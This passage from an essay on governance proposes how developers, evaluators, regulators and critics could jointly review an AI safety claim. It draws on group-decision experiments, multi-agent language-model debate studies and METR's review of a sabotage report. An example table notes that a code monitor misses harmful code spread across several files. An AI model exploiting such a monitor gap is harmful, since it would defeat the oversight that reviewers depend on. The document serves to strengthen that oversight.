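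Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether groups decide better when their members disagree beforehand. They had 135 groups of three people choose among four job candidates. When all three members started out preferring the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members had disagreed did significantly better, even when nobody had favoured the right candidate at the start, and better still when one member had. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with two others or all three disagreed with one another. Disagreement helped mainly because members discussed the case more intensively, and partly because the discussion was less one-sided.

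So a wrong position can improve a group's decision if somebody holds it sincerely and the others have to deal with it. This is a reason to admit rival positions that most people expect to fail, and a weaker reason to appoint a devil's advocate, who objects because it is their job. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared the two with 201 employees and managers, and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option.

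*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), a meta-analysis of 72 studies, found that teams shared more information when their discussion was structured and cooperative. But they shared less when their members had less knowledge in common, which is when sharing would help most.

In these experiments the best option is built into the materials, and a typical participant gains nothing by hiding a fact. People reviewing a company's safety claim have interests and confidentiality agreements, which may keep some of them from sharing what they know. METR's staff, Anthropic's staff and outside critics each know things the others don't.

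### Language models that debate

Researchers have also had several language models argue over the answer to a question. Usually, each model answers, reads the others' answers and reasons, and revises its own answer. After a few rounds, the models vote. The obvious comparison is with models that vote without discussion.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine sets of questions. Debate did not reliably beat asking a single model several times and taking its most common answer, even though it used more computing. Mixing different models in one debate helped, which fits the finding that people gain from real differences.

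In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li separated the effects of discussion and voting on seven sets of questions and found that voting accounted for most of the gain. They also proved, for a simplified model of how debaters revise their answers, that discussion alone leaves the expected share of correct answers unchanged. Suppose five models are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote is then right about 68% of the time. If the models instead talk until they all agree, and the talk does not change the expected share of correct answers, their unanimous answer is right only 60% of the time, because the discussion has removed the independence that made the vote useful. Choi and colleagues were able to improve the debates by pushing the models' revisions towards correction.

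Discussion can also lower accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that models often abandoned a correct answer after reading another model's faulty reasoning. This sometimes happened even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, so being outvoted doesn't fully explain it. The models tended to agree with each other rather than challenge a bad argument. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that extra rounds of discussion before a vote reduced performance, while extra participants improved it. Voting did 13.2% better than requiring consensus on reasoning tasks, but consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks.

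Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave language models hidden-profile problems. Groups of models were less accurate than a single model that had all the facts, and about as accurate as groups of people. Models told to cooperate agreed too readily, while those told to contradict each other had difficulty reaching any decision.

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may argue better. The questions also had known answers, which a safety review lacks. Still, like the research on people, the experiments suggest that reviewers should write down their own judgements before they read anyone else's, including the developer's internal review.

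### Four requirements for reviewing a safety claim

The findings so far suggest four requirements for a forum in which a developer, its evaluators, regulators and critics argue about one safety claim. They apply even if the argument happens in several venues, as long as someone keeps a common record.

**An open list of rival positions.** The developer should list the alternatives it compared with its own plan or rating, and other parties should be able to add to the list. Lewiński and Aakhus (2023), in *Normative Evaluation of Polylogues*, evaluate polylogues by how the reasons for rival positions contrast, so the developer should not be the only one choosing the rivals. The list should include "none of these". For a risk rating, the rivals might be a higher rating or a different measure of the risk, such as the one the objectors to Site C obtained.

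The forum should keep a record of each objection and its status. The record should mark which parts of the claim are accepted, disputed or not examined, and it should distinguish objections that the developer has answered to the objector's satisfaction from those it has only replied to.

The forum should log each party's commitments so that every other party can see what it has asserted, conceded or withdrawn, and before whom. Where a premise is confidential, the log can record that it exists and who has checked it.

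Assigning a named reviewer to each part of the argument makes it harder for people to assume that somebody else is checking it, as happened in the Nimrod case. This works only if the reviewer must also say what they examined. The experiments on devil's advocates suggest choosing someone who really has doubts about that part.

A fragment of such a record, invented for the coding assistant that is safe "with the monitoring described here", might look like this:

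| Part of the claim | Who must check it | Objection | Developer's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches harmful code | Evaluator | It misses harmful code spread over several files | New tests with such code | Answered; evaluator agrees, critic does not |
| Customers keep the monitor running | Regulator | No contract requires this | A new clause is being drafted | Open |
| The tests resemble customers' work | Auditor | None so far | None | Not examined |

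A reader who counted objections might think the third part was the strongest, but it is the one about which the parties know least.

Most of this is not specific to polylogues. Engineers already keep hazard logs, which list each known danger and record whether it is still open. Many draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims and evidence, and its third version (2021) added a way to mark challenges to parts of an argument. The notation does not require a challenge to show who made it, who accepts the answer or which other plan the challenger prefers, and an argument among several parties needs all three.

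METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report came close to meeting the second requirement by giving a verdict on each claim. It only partly met the third, because Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist stayed confidential. The review did not compare Anthropic's plan with other plans, and the arrangement assigned no one to check what METR had no time for.

In September 2026, AI companies promised further scrutiny from outside auditors and from evaluators embedded in the companies. Embedded evaluators mainly improve access. The six METR employees at Anthropic can look for facts that the company did not think to mention, which should help with hidden profiles. But having access does not settle who checks which part of the case, so they would still have to list what they did not check. They will also work every day beside people who believe in the company's case and may drift towards agreeing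 with them, which is a reason to have them record their own views early.

An auditor normally checks whether an organisation has followed existing rules. That is suited to finding out whether a company kept to its own safety policy, but not to judging whether the policy is good enough or whether another release plan would be safer. Auditors would also be well placed to check the record, for instance whether it includes every objection and whether each named reviewer did the work. Neither role gives a place to customers, outside critics or anyone else with a rival position.

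### Delay, swamping and strategic objections

Every alternative on the list takes time to assess. Four release plans make six pairs to compare, and eight make 28. Delay can also do harm, for example by keeping a useful security tool from people who would use it to fix flaws. The forum can limit delay by separating the record from the decision. A developer or regulator could set a date and decide while some objections are still open, as Anthropic did in 2025, as long as the record lists those objections.

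A forum open to everyone can be swamped with objections. If 500 arrive and each takes half an hour to read and classify, one person needs 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, before anyone starts answering them. Language models make it easy to write objections that look serious. Clerks can merge duplicates and rank first the objections that would overturn the main claim if they were right. This sorting needs judgement, because a serious objection can look minor to someone who does not understand it.

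Some people will object for strategic reasons. A competitor may want to delay a release, and a campaigner may repeat an objection in new words after losing the argument. Requiring objectors to name the part of the claim they dispute, and to declare any interest they have, would discourage some of this. An interested party can still be right, so a declared interest is not a reason to ignore the objection. Developers can abuse the record as well. A company could encourage hundreds of trivial objections, answer them all, and announce that it had dealt with 99% of criticisms without having answered the one that mattered.

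The remedies for all three problems are rules about relevance, form and deadlines, which are the rules Pimenova blames for shutting out objections to Trans Mountain. A List of Issues prevents swamping but also keeps out an issue that nobody foresaw. No design removes this conflict, but abuse is easier to detect if the forum publishes each objection it turns away, with the reason, and lets someone outside the forum reopen the matter. The Federal Court of Appeal had that power in the pipeline case, and the Board had to hold new hearings. AI developers that review their own models under their own rules have no such court unless a law provides one.
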